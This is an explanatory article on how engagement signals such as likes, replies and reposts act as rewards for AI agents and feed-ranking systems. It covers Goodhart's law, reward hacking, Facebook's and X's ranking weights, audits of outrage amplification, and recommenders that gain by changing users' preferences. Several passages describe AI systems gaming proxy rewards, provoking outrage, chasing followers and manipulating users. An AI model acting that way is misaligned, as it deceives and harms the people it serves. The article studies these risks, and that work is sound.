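# How engagement rewards can push AI agents toward manipulation

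## How likes, shares and replies become rewards for AI agents

Social media companies record whether people like, share, reply to, click on or linger over each post. Each recorded reaction is an engagement signal. Platforms use counts of these signals to decide which posts to show first, and developers can use them to train and steer AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as posting, replying or recommending without a person approving each one. Most of the agents discussed here are language models, programs that have learned to write from large amounts of text.

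Reinforcement learning is the usual way to shape a system's behaviour with a score. The system takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and enters a new situation. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T], the expected sum of rewards over a task. The same formula applies whether the reward comes from a won game, a passed test or a like.

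Likes are easy to measure, so they stand in for aims that are harder to measure, such as a reader's wish to learn something or laugh, or a company's wish for readers who come back. A measurable quantity that replaces the real aim is a proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is the true value of an output and r̃ is its score on the proxy. A gap of the same size for every output does no harm, because the best output still scores highest. A gap that varies causes problems, because a system can then raise its score by moving towards outputs that the proxy overrates.

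### Four routes from reactions to behaviour

A feed can use engagement to rank an agent's posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes this system on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Posts collect votes, accounts collect a running total called karma, and feeds order posts by score. The agent may learn nothing from this, in which case the same model keeps writing the same mix of posts, and readers see more of the ones that drew votes.

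A developer can also use people's reactions to train the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The simplest way is to train it on popular examples. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compared a model trained on top-liked comments with one trained on random comments. The first model's comments had an estimated engagement score of 7.25 and the second's 2.20, though the estimate was based on text similarity, not the reactions of live readers.

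Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, used reinforcement learning to train Walter, a prototype that writes Bluesky posts about news articles. They collected existing posts about articles, added up each one's reposts, replies and likes, and subtracted the account's usual score so that posts would not rank higher just because the account had a large following. They could not publish thousands of drafts and wait for likes, so they rewarded drafts for resembling successful old posts. The program multiplied a draft's similarity to each old post by that post's adjusted score and used the highest result as the reward.

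An agent that can see its scores can respond to them without any change to its weights. Song and colleagues gave a language model a task, labelled its answer with the word "Reward" and a number, then put both the answer and the label into the next prompt and asked again. Over many rounds, the answers improved on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. Performance dropped when the researchers left the rewards out. An agent whose memory file holds its old posts and their vote counts is in a similar position, although votes are a much noisier signal than whether a sum is correct. It is less clear what happens on real platforms. *MoltNet* (2026), an analysis of 148,000 Moltbook agents, found that agents posted more after a highly upvoted post and then drifted from their stated persona. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found only limited drift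 in what agents posted about.

Finally, an operator can keep the versions that perform well and drop the rest. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta did this with its chat characters. It gave each new model to a random share of users for a week and compared their engagement with that of users on the current model. Meta also trained on user reactions, so its product combined training with selection. This kind of selection doesn't require a written reward. Someone who runs twenty agents with different instructions, and every month copies the five with the most followers, will end up with agents that are good at gaining followers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists replacing agents based on their performance after release among the pressures that could matter more in future.

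Distinguishing these routes matters because blocking one can leave the others open. For example, deleting vote counts from an agent's memory stops the agent from adapting to them, but an operator can still read the counts and retire unpopular agents.

### What the weights do

The scoring formula can change which post earns the higher reward, as an invented example shows. Two posts each reach 1,000 viewers. Post A gets 60 likes, 5 reposts and 10 replies. Post B gets 30 likes, 15 reposts and 60 replies. The table shows their scores on likes alone, then with likes weighted 1 and reposts and replies weighted 5 each, and then with the weights Krishnan and Evans chose for Walter, which are 9 for a repost, 4 for a reply and 1 for a like.

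| | Likes | Reposts | Replies | Likes alone | Weights 1, 5, 5 | Walter's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 60 | 5 | 10 | 60 | 135 | 145 |
| Post B | 30 | 15 | 60 | 30 | 405 | 405 |

The readers and their reactions are the same in every column, but A scores twice as high as B on likes alone, while B scores nearly three times as high as A on either weighted formula. If reposts and replies share a weight w, A scores 60 + 15w and B scores 30 + 75w, so B scores higher when a repost or reply counts for more than half a like.

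Suppose A explains a new bus timetable, and B accuses the council of cutting routes to punish one neighbourhood. Forty of B's sixty replies dispute the accusation, but the formula still counts them at full value. An agent trained on likes would learn to write more posts like A, while an agent trained on the weighted score would learn to write more like B, even though nobody asked for accusations. Krishnan and Evans gave replies extra weight as a sign of active engagement, a description that suits some replies but fits complaints poorly. Reposts have the same problem. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, point out that Twitter's metric did not separate plain retweets from retweets with an added comment, and that offensive or sensational wording is an easy way to get the second kind. Facebook and X have also ranked posts with their own weighted formulas.

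### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This idea is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed a version of it in 1975.

In one example from Immorlica and colleagues, a post's engagement is the sum of its quality and its attention-getting tricks. Readers gain from quality and lose from tricks. A unit of quality takes the creator one unit of effort, while a unit of tricks takes γ, which is less than 1. If γ is 0.1, a creator can gain the same engagement through tricks with a tenth of the effort that quality would require. The only limit is that readers eventually stop reading.

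What happens when someone selects posts on engagement depends on how hard they select. Take 1,000 invented posts whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Of these, 990 use no tricks. Ten use tricks worth 20 points each, and those ten are of ordinary quality. Rank all 1,000 by engagement and keep the top part:

| Posts kept | Average quality of those kept |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5.0 |
| Top 500 | 7.5 |
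| Top 100 | 9.1 |
| Top 20 | 7.5 |
| Top 10 | 5.0 |

Mild selection works well because engagement mostly tracks quality. Keeping the tenth of posts with the most engagement nearly doubles average quality. As selection gets stricter, the ten trick posts, which always rank highest, make up a growing share of the posts kept, until the top ten are no better in quality than a random draw. They are also worse for readers, who are exposed to the tricks. Longer training, more candidate posts and more competitors all have the same effect as moving down this table.

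El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove general versions of the result. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, and study G among the highest values of M. The outcome depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often extreme discrepancies occur. If G and ξ both follow a bell curve, extremes are rare, and selecting more strictly for high M keeps improving G, even though the correlation between M and G slowly weakens. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, in which huge values are uncommon but not negligible, G rises at first, then falls sharply and ends up back at the value it had with no selection. As a rough guide for such heavy tails, they suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting beyond about the top half can be counterproductive, and that selecting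 the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

These theorems mostly assume that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. That is hard to believe of posts, because the people who use tricks may well be the ones with little to say. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. If the goal and the discrepancy follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the outcome stays benign. But the paper also constructs a case in which large discrepancies go together with low values of the goal, and selection then drives the goal to its minimum. Which case fits social media is an empirical question. On Moltbook, the median post has no upvotes and the top one has 7,858, according to *Form Without Function*, so the measure is certainly heavy-tailed, but this does not establish that the discrepancy is heavy-tailed too.

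When a system scores well on a proxy reward by means that defeat its purpose, researchers call it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Likes alone and the weighted score are a hackable pair, with "write posts like A" and "write posts like B" as the two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including ones that choose at random, every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant. Practically every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, so the definition cannot predict whether a particular training run will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, under which hacking has occurred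 when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from.

About 100 steps into one of Walter's training runs, the model began answering every prompt with the article's title and a link, eight identical posts at a time. These posts avoided the penalties that Krishnan and Evans had set for bad writing, and because all eight earned the same reward, training gave the model no signal to change. *PushGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes push notifications, reports that clicks respond strongly to idols' names and specific numbers. Its developers held off using reinforcement learning because they concluded it could amplify this effect and produce notifications that misstate what is in the video.

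### Manipulation, outrage and growth

A bare link or a celebrity's name is not manipulation in any serious sense, so it helps to have criteria for what is. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An AI system can manipulate people without any designer wanting it to, but a reward does not supply all four criteria in the same way.

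A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. In the bus example, the system gained an incentive to provoke people when someone set the weight on replies to 5. A system with such an incentive may still not learn to manipulate people if it is too weak or its training is too short. Language models can also pick up manipulative habits without this incentive, by imitating the text they learned from.

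An agent rewarded for replies can harm readers as a by-product, because a count of replies doesn't measure whether readers were misled. Carroll and colleagues discuss one account of harm, in which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Applying this account requires guessing how people would have changed anyway and judging which changes are bad.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Much of it exists before any reward is applied, because few users know what a feed or chatbot is optimised for. A reward can increase covertness when hidden influence draws more reactions than open influence.

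Intent is the hardest to define. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to the system, not its makers, when the system's behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about an objective. They use the word functionally, without claiming that the system has an inner life. Training on a reward could produce such planning. A ranking program that puts angry posts on top because they draw replies may involve no planning, but a language model that reasons about its audience before it posts comes closer to having intent.

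Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition of manipulation, but they think it probably has to be covert, and they warn that a definition without intent would count accidents. A more recent paper, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user, and does not require harm. The common core is influence that serves the influencer's objective, is at least partly hidden and bypasses the target's judgement. Deception is one form of manipulation, but manipulation can also use only true statements, as when someone keeps a friend from flying by listing recent plane crashes.

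Two narrower terms describe effects that need not involve manipulation. Outrage amplification means that angry or hostile content gets more reach than it would have without the ranking or reward in question. Showing this requires a comparison, since many replies under an angry post are not enough to prove it. Immorlica and colleagues used survey data on tweets from 1,730 people's feeds and found a weak correlation between how angry an author seemed and how many favourites the tweet had (0.131 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.086 in the chronological one). Among political tweets, the correlation was lower in the engagement-ranked feed (0.092) than in the chronological one (0.138). Anger and popularity are therefore somewhat linked even in a feed without engagement ranking, although the tweets in it had collected favourites from across the platform, including from ranked feeds.

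Growth-seeking means pursuing followers, karma or reach to earn more reward later, regardless of the worth of what is posted. If post A reached 2,000 people instead of 1,000 and they reacted at the same rate, its weighted score would double from 135 to 270 with no change to the text. An agent rewarded on total reactions over many posts therefore has reason to build an audience first. One Moltbook profile quoted in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes its agent as "speedrunning Moltbook karma", though this is only an illustration and a human owner may have written it. Krishnan and Evans's method of subtracting each account's usual score would remove much of the benefit, because a bigger audience soon raises that usual score.

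### Many agents at once

All of this could happen with a single agent and a human audience, but with several agents the rewards become relative. In the experiments in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two agents write competing messages and 20 simulated readers pick the one they prefer. The majority's choice goes into the training data and the other message is discarded, however good it was. Immorlica and colleagues likewise give a creator a payoff only when the platform shows that creator's post. Under a rule like this, post A's 60 likes earn no reward whenever post B is competing with it. Selection also becomes harsher with more rivals. A feed with ten slots and 1,000 agents, each offering one post, falls in the bottom row of the quality table even if no agent has trained very hard.

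Agents read each other's posts, reply to them and, on Moltbook, cast the votes. *MoltNet* reports that hostile posts early in a thread increased conflict in the replies, although the agents seldom escalated a quarrel and tended to drop out instead. Agents can also influence each other through training data. Walter learned from successful posts on Bluesky, and if other agents had written those posts, Walter would have learned the tricks that worked for them.

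Agents are harder to test when their rivals adapt to them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that tests on a fixed dataset miss the feedback between an algorithm and the environment it changes. An agent that behaves well on last month's posts has been tested only against how its rivals behaved then, and they will adapt to it once it is released.

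## Ranking by engagement on Facebook and X

Thousands of posts compete for each screen of a Facebook or X feed, and a ranking program decides which ones a user sees first. It starts by gathering candidates. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, describes its pool as the posts from a user's friends, Pages and groups, without those it has flagged for breaking its rules. X adds posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow. A machine-learning model then looks at what the user has done before, along with many other signals, and predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in each possible way. The program multiplies every prediction by a ranking weight and adds up the results:

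score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ could be the probability that this user will like the post, and w₁ would then be the weight for a like. Finally, the program sorts the candidates by score and makes some adjustments, such as preventing one author from filling the screen.

A feed multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular reader will react in that way, whereas the bus example used reactions that had already happened. The same post can therefore rank first for one person and fortieth for another. The model learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, while company staff choose the weights. If a user often argues with posts about immigration, the model predicts a reply to the next one, and the weight on replies determines how far that prediction raises the post.

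### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations between friends and family. The *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) published the points system Facebook used to score these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a comment or reshare that the company classed as significant earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

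Facebook began giving emoji reactions five points to a "like"'s one in 2017, before the 2018 change. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Washington Post*) reported that the extra value applied to all five of the newer reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"). According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook had introduced the emoji because people were talking to each other less on the platform, and it reasoned that choosing one took more effort than tapping "like" and so showed a stronger emotional response.

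One Facebook employee warned early on that the weighting could lead to a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to an extract from the *Post* article in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*. Documents quoted by Canal Meio show that an employee wrote in April of that year that political figures were weaponising anger reactions, though the employee and colleagues added that they did not yet have much evidence.

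Publishers and political parties also noticed the new formula. Hagey and Horwitz reported that Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were doing best, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Europe. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the change in the algorithm. Other events in Polish politics may also have contributed. By its own account, though, the team learned what the algorithm rewarded and changed its posts to match, much as reinforcement learning changes a model's output to earn more reward.

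Facebook lowered the value of each emoji reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half likes in 2020. In September 2020 it set the value of "angry" to zero, which had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post about the *Post*'s findings. For posts about politics and health, the company also dropped the part of the formula that predicted how far other users would spread them. Its spokesman told the *Post* that the goal of encouraging interactions between friends and family "remains unchanged" and that staff continually refine the formula.

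Some critics thought the coverage unfair to Facebook. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often, so it did far more to promote posts. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* likewise objected that the *Post*'s article mentioned all five emoji but concentrated on one. The critics are right that Facebook never gave a bonus to anger alone. But a ranking formula affects each post separately, so a post that draws mostly "angry" reactions gains nothing from "love" reactions to other posts. The company's 2019 finding was about which posts drew the angry reactions, and the overall popularity of "love" doesn't address that.

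### X's published weights

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published part of its ranking code in March of that year. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the code, reports that it weighted a like at 0.5 and a reply at 13.5, or 27 times as much. According to the newsletter helloai, a reply that drew a response from the post's author had a weight of 75, and a user's report of a post had a weight of roughly −369. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics relayed an early reading that valued a reply at 27 reposts, which would be 54 likes. Twitter updated the file once soon after the release, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted, and that may explain the difference.

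Later releases described the machinery without the numbers. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* pointed out that nobody could tell from such a release why certain posts were so prominent. The AI company xAI, which maintains the code, published the working weights in August 2026, and *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists them in full. The most important ones, next to their 2023 counterparts, are:

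| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2026 list also assigns −58.8 to muting the author, −43.2 to tapping "not interested" and −31.2 to blocking. Each second of reading time counts for 0.004.

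*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains that the weights multiply the probability that one particular viewer will act. The weighted sum does not count the reports or likes that a post already has, so people were wrong when they soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and without a large weight it would never affect the ranking. A comment in the code gives the same reason for the high weight on copying links.

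An invented case shows how the numbers interact. For one viewer, the model puts the chance of a like at 10% for a recipe and 4% for a rant about a politician. The chance of a reply is 1% for the recipe and 5% for the rant, and each has a 1% chance of a repost. The viewer would report the recipe one time in 10,000 and the rant one time in 2,000. On these four actions alone, the scores are:

| | 2023 weights | 2026 weights |
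|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.158 | 0.087 |
| Rant | 0.521 | 0.163 |
| Rant, if the chance of a report doubles | 0.336 | 0.046 |

The rant outscores the recipe by more than three to one under the 2023 weights and by less than two to one under the 2026 weights. If the viewer is twice as likely to report the rant, it falls behind the recipe under the 2026 weights but stays well ahead under the 2023 weights. A provocative post does best when it makes people want to reply but not report it. With enough experimentation, a person or an AI agent could find that balance without seeing the code.

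After adding up the score, the program multiplies it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, down to a floor of 25%. The program can also raise one little-seen post from an account with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. If two people follow each other, the program raises the weight on replies to their original posts from 5 to 20. This gives an agent trying to reach more people an obvious reason to collect accounts that will follow it back, whatever it plans to post.

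### An audit of Twitter's feed

The weights alone don't show whether ranking by engagement makes a real feed angrier. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two feeds for the same people. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, covering the screen while it worked. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements.

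Participants then rated all the tweets in a random order, without labels showing which feed each came from. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and reported how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was about politics or social issues, they also judged its ideological leaning and whether the author expressed hostility to political opponents, and reported how they felt about each political side after reading it. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

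The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
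| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Authors' sadness and anxiety also rose, by a little over 0.2 each. Readers might misjudge a stranger's mood, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the same tweets, and its labels showed the same pattern.

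This is outrage amplification. It is compatible with the weak link between anger and favourites that Immorlica and colleagues found, because anger can make a particular user likely to reply to a tweet without making the tweet popular across the whole platform.

Participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, although across all tweets they wanted its selection very slightly more (last row of the table). This measure tested whether people simply like angry tweets and the algorithm finds them more efficiently than a list of followed accounts can. Twitter's own experiments had nevertheless found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. For political posts at least, time and clicks were therefore a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

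Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not. They then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The people who wrote the tweets in this feed were less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement-based feed, and its readers felt happier. It also contained less partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed.

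Nearly all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement-based feed. People who pick their own posts may therefore get a calmer feed that agrees with them more. The researchers then tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, which greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more of their own side. Other teams have since tested alternatives to engagement on live feeds.

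The third feed had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, so a platform with millions of posts might get a different result. The sample was also more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and younger, with 53% under 35 against 33% in a national survey. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors who have learned what it promotes write tweets to suit it, which then appear in chronological feeds too. Both effects would make the true effect of ranking larger than the audit's figures.

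### Replies and ragebait

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that posts express, such as caring, tradition or obedience to rules, with the values that users say they hold. Journalists covering the paper in August 2026 reported that X was filling feeds with ragebait (posts that gain attention by making people angry), which the paper did not measure. One example is 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

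A browser extension collected feeds from 715 US users in September and October 2024. A language model scored each post for 19 basic values from a standard scheme in psychology. The researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed, and correlated the result with each user's own priorities. The correlation ranges from −1, when two lists rank the values in opposite orders, to 1, when they rank them identically.

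| Users' stated values compared with | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The accounts people chose to follow matched their values reasonably well (0.30), as did the posts they liked and reposted, but the posts the algorithm selected from those accounts did not. In a replication, the figure for promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

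Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the mismatch. People reply to posts they object to, the model learns to predict more replies to such posts, and the large weight on replies puts more of these posts in the feed. Democrats may be affected most because X has many posts expressing Republican values for them to object to.

The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded reactions, and only 961 reactions, from 149 people, had value labels. If the share was the same among those, the reply figures rest on about 65 replies. The researchers took their estimate of the reply weight, up to 27 times that of a like, from the 2023 file, although the feeds they studied date from late 2024. Their measure also fits ragebait only loosely, since a post can celebrate tradition without making anyone angry. The study is observational, and Epstein and colleagues write that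 the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported their explanation, responding that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that the company had known angry replies caused people to see more of it. Bier said that X had since given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no data for the reduction. The published code adds 15 to a reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. It lifts friends' posts above angry posts from strangers when the model predicts a reply, but it doesn't penalise the angry posts.

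### How likes teach people to post

People also see the likes and shares their own posts receive, and can learn from them. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, using a classifier trained to identify expressions of moral outrage. When a user's outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual, the user tended to express more outrage afterwards. The effect was small, with a doubling of feedback predicting an increase of about 2 to 3% the next day, but a user can receive feedback every day for years.

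Tweets alone can't rule out other causes, such as a scandal that makes people angrier and also makes their readers like more posts. The researchers therefore ran two experiments with 240 participants on a simulated version of Twitter, where they controlled the feedback. Participants learned to choose outraged posts when those posts earned more likes, and they also copied the people around them. Likes had less effect on real users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, probably because those users could easily see that it was the norm.

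Likes therefore influence what people post as well as how posts are ranked. They influence posters even in a chronological feed, as long as the like counts are visible. They also affect any AI agent that learns from popular human posts, as Walter did on Bluesky. Some of the people who wrote those posts had already adjusted to their audience, so the agent starts with habits that likes helped shape.

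### Do feeds change attitudes?

Researchers disagree about whether ranking by engagement changes what people believe. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not detectably change. This is compatible with the results of Milli and colleagues, who asked people for their reaction to each tweet immediately after they read it, since irritation may fade within hours.

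Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suspected that the Meta experiment had missed effects of the ranked feed because it only tested turning the feed off. If a ranked feed changes people early on and the change lasts, turning the feed off later will have no effect. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid X users in the United States to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

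Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but switching the other way moved opinion to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations and came mostly from Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

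The first 100 posts in participants' feeds suggest how this happened. Ranked posts averaged nearly five times as many likes as chronological ones (13,212 against 2,781). Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27% more likely to appear in the ranked feed, while those from news organisations were 58% less likely. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would still appear if someone later went back to chronological order, which could explain why turning the algorithm off has so little effect.

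The study is the strongest evidence that a live engagement-based feed can shift opinions, but it has weaknesses. The finding about turning the algorithm on depends on the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. They had chosen to avoid the ranked feed and may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture. For most participants, the researchers relied on self-reports to tell whether they had stayed on their assigned feed. X's owner also has political views, and Gauthier and colleagues caution that such effects depend on the owner's preferences. An outsider can't easily separate the influence of the engagement weights from that of the company's other choices.

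Another experiment kept X's ranking but moved hostile political posts within it. A browser extension used a language model to spot posts that attacked opponents or supported political violence, then moved them up for some users and down for others. Gauthier and colleagues note that this did affect how people felt about the other party. Users who saw more of these posts felt more anger and sadness, whether they were Democrats or Republicans, according to The Decoder. Users who saw fewer spent a little less time on X and liked fewer posts, so a company that judged the change by engagement would have counted it as a loss.

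The null results for polarisation may therefore reflect the fact that switching a whole feed on or off changes several things at once. A ranked feed adds entertainment and hostility and removes news, and the effects of these changes could partly cancel out. Seven weeks or three months may also be too short to shift something as settled as party loyalty.

All of these experiments change what a few thousand people see while everyone else's feed stays the same, a limitation that Milli and colleagues raise about the Meta study. Politicians, publishers and ordinary users still write for the ranking most people have, and people in the chronological group read those posts too. If the ranking mainly affects what people write, as the Polish party's account suggests, both groups see the affected posts, and comparing the groups won't reveal that effect.

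## Recommenders that gain by changing their users

The ranking formulas on Facebook and X score each post by how a user is likely to react to it now. They don't account for how the post changes the user, who may come back tomorrow angrier, better informed or tired of the subject. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many steps may get more engagement by changing what people like than by serving their existing tastes.

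Researchers usually describe this as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the current state and the chosen action set the probability of each possible next state. The goal is again the policy with the highest expected total reward, now with a discount on later rewards:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0, only the next reaction counts, and researchers call the system myopic.

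In a feed, the action is the choice of item and the reward may be a click. The state has to include the user's preferences, which the system can't observe. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. Each recommendation can also change these preferences and so affect later clicks. A system can exploit this without a theory of what users want, since trial and error can find the sequences of items that earn the most clicks in total.

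### Three rounds or ten

Suppose a neutral item gets 0.5 clicks each time a system shows it. A polarising item gets 0.3 clicks each of the first three times the system shows it. By then the user has come to like it, and it gets 0.8 clicks each time after that.

| Rounds | Clicks from the neutral item | Clicks from the polarising item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

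A system that maximises total clicks over three rounds should show the neutral item, while one that maximises them over ten should show the polarising one. If the rounds continue forever and clicks are discounted by a factor of γ per round, the polarising item yields more discounted clicks when 0.3 + 0.5γ³ > 0.5, or when γ is above about 0.74.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version for users who can permanently switch from one set of preferences to another. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, causing the switch is the best policy over a long enough horizon. This is because the system gives up reward only once, to cause the switch, and collects the gain in every later round.

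A longer horizon can also remove the incentive to show clickbait. Clickbait draws more engagement now but lowers users' trust in the feed, so a myopic system favors it, while a system with a longer horizon can account for the later loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon therefore helps only when changing the user would have led to more clicks later.

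### How selection can defeat a short horizon

Setting γ to 0 may not be enough to produce a short horizon, even where one would help. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A news recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its readers like or by driving some of them away. The shift isn't always bad, since a collision warning also changes its own data when it prevents crashes.

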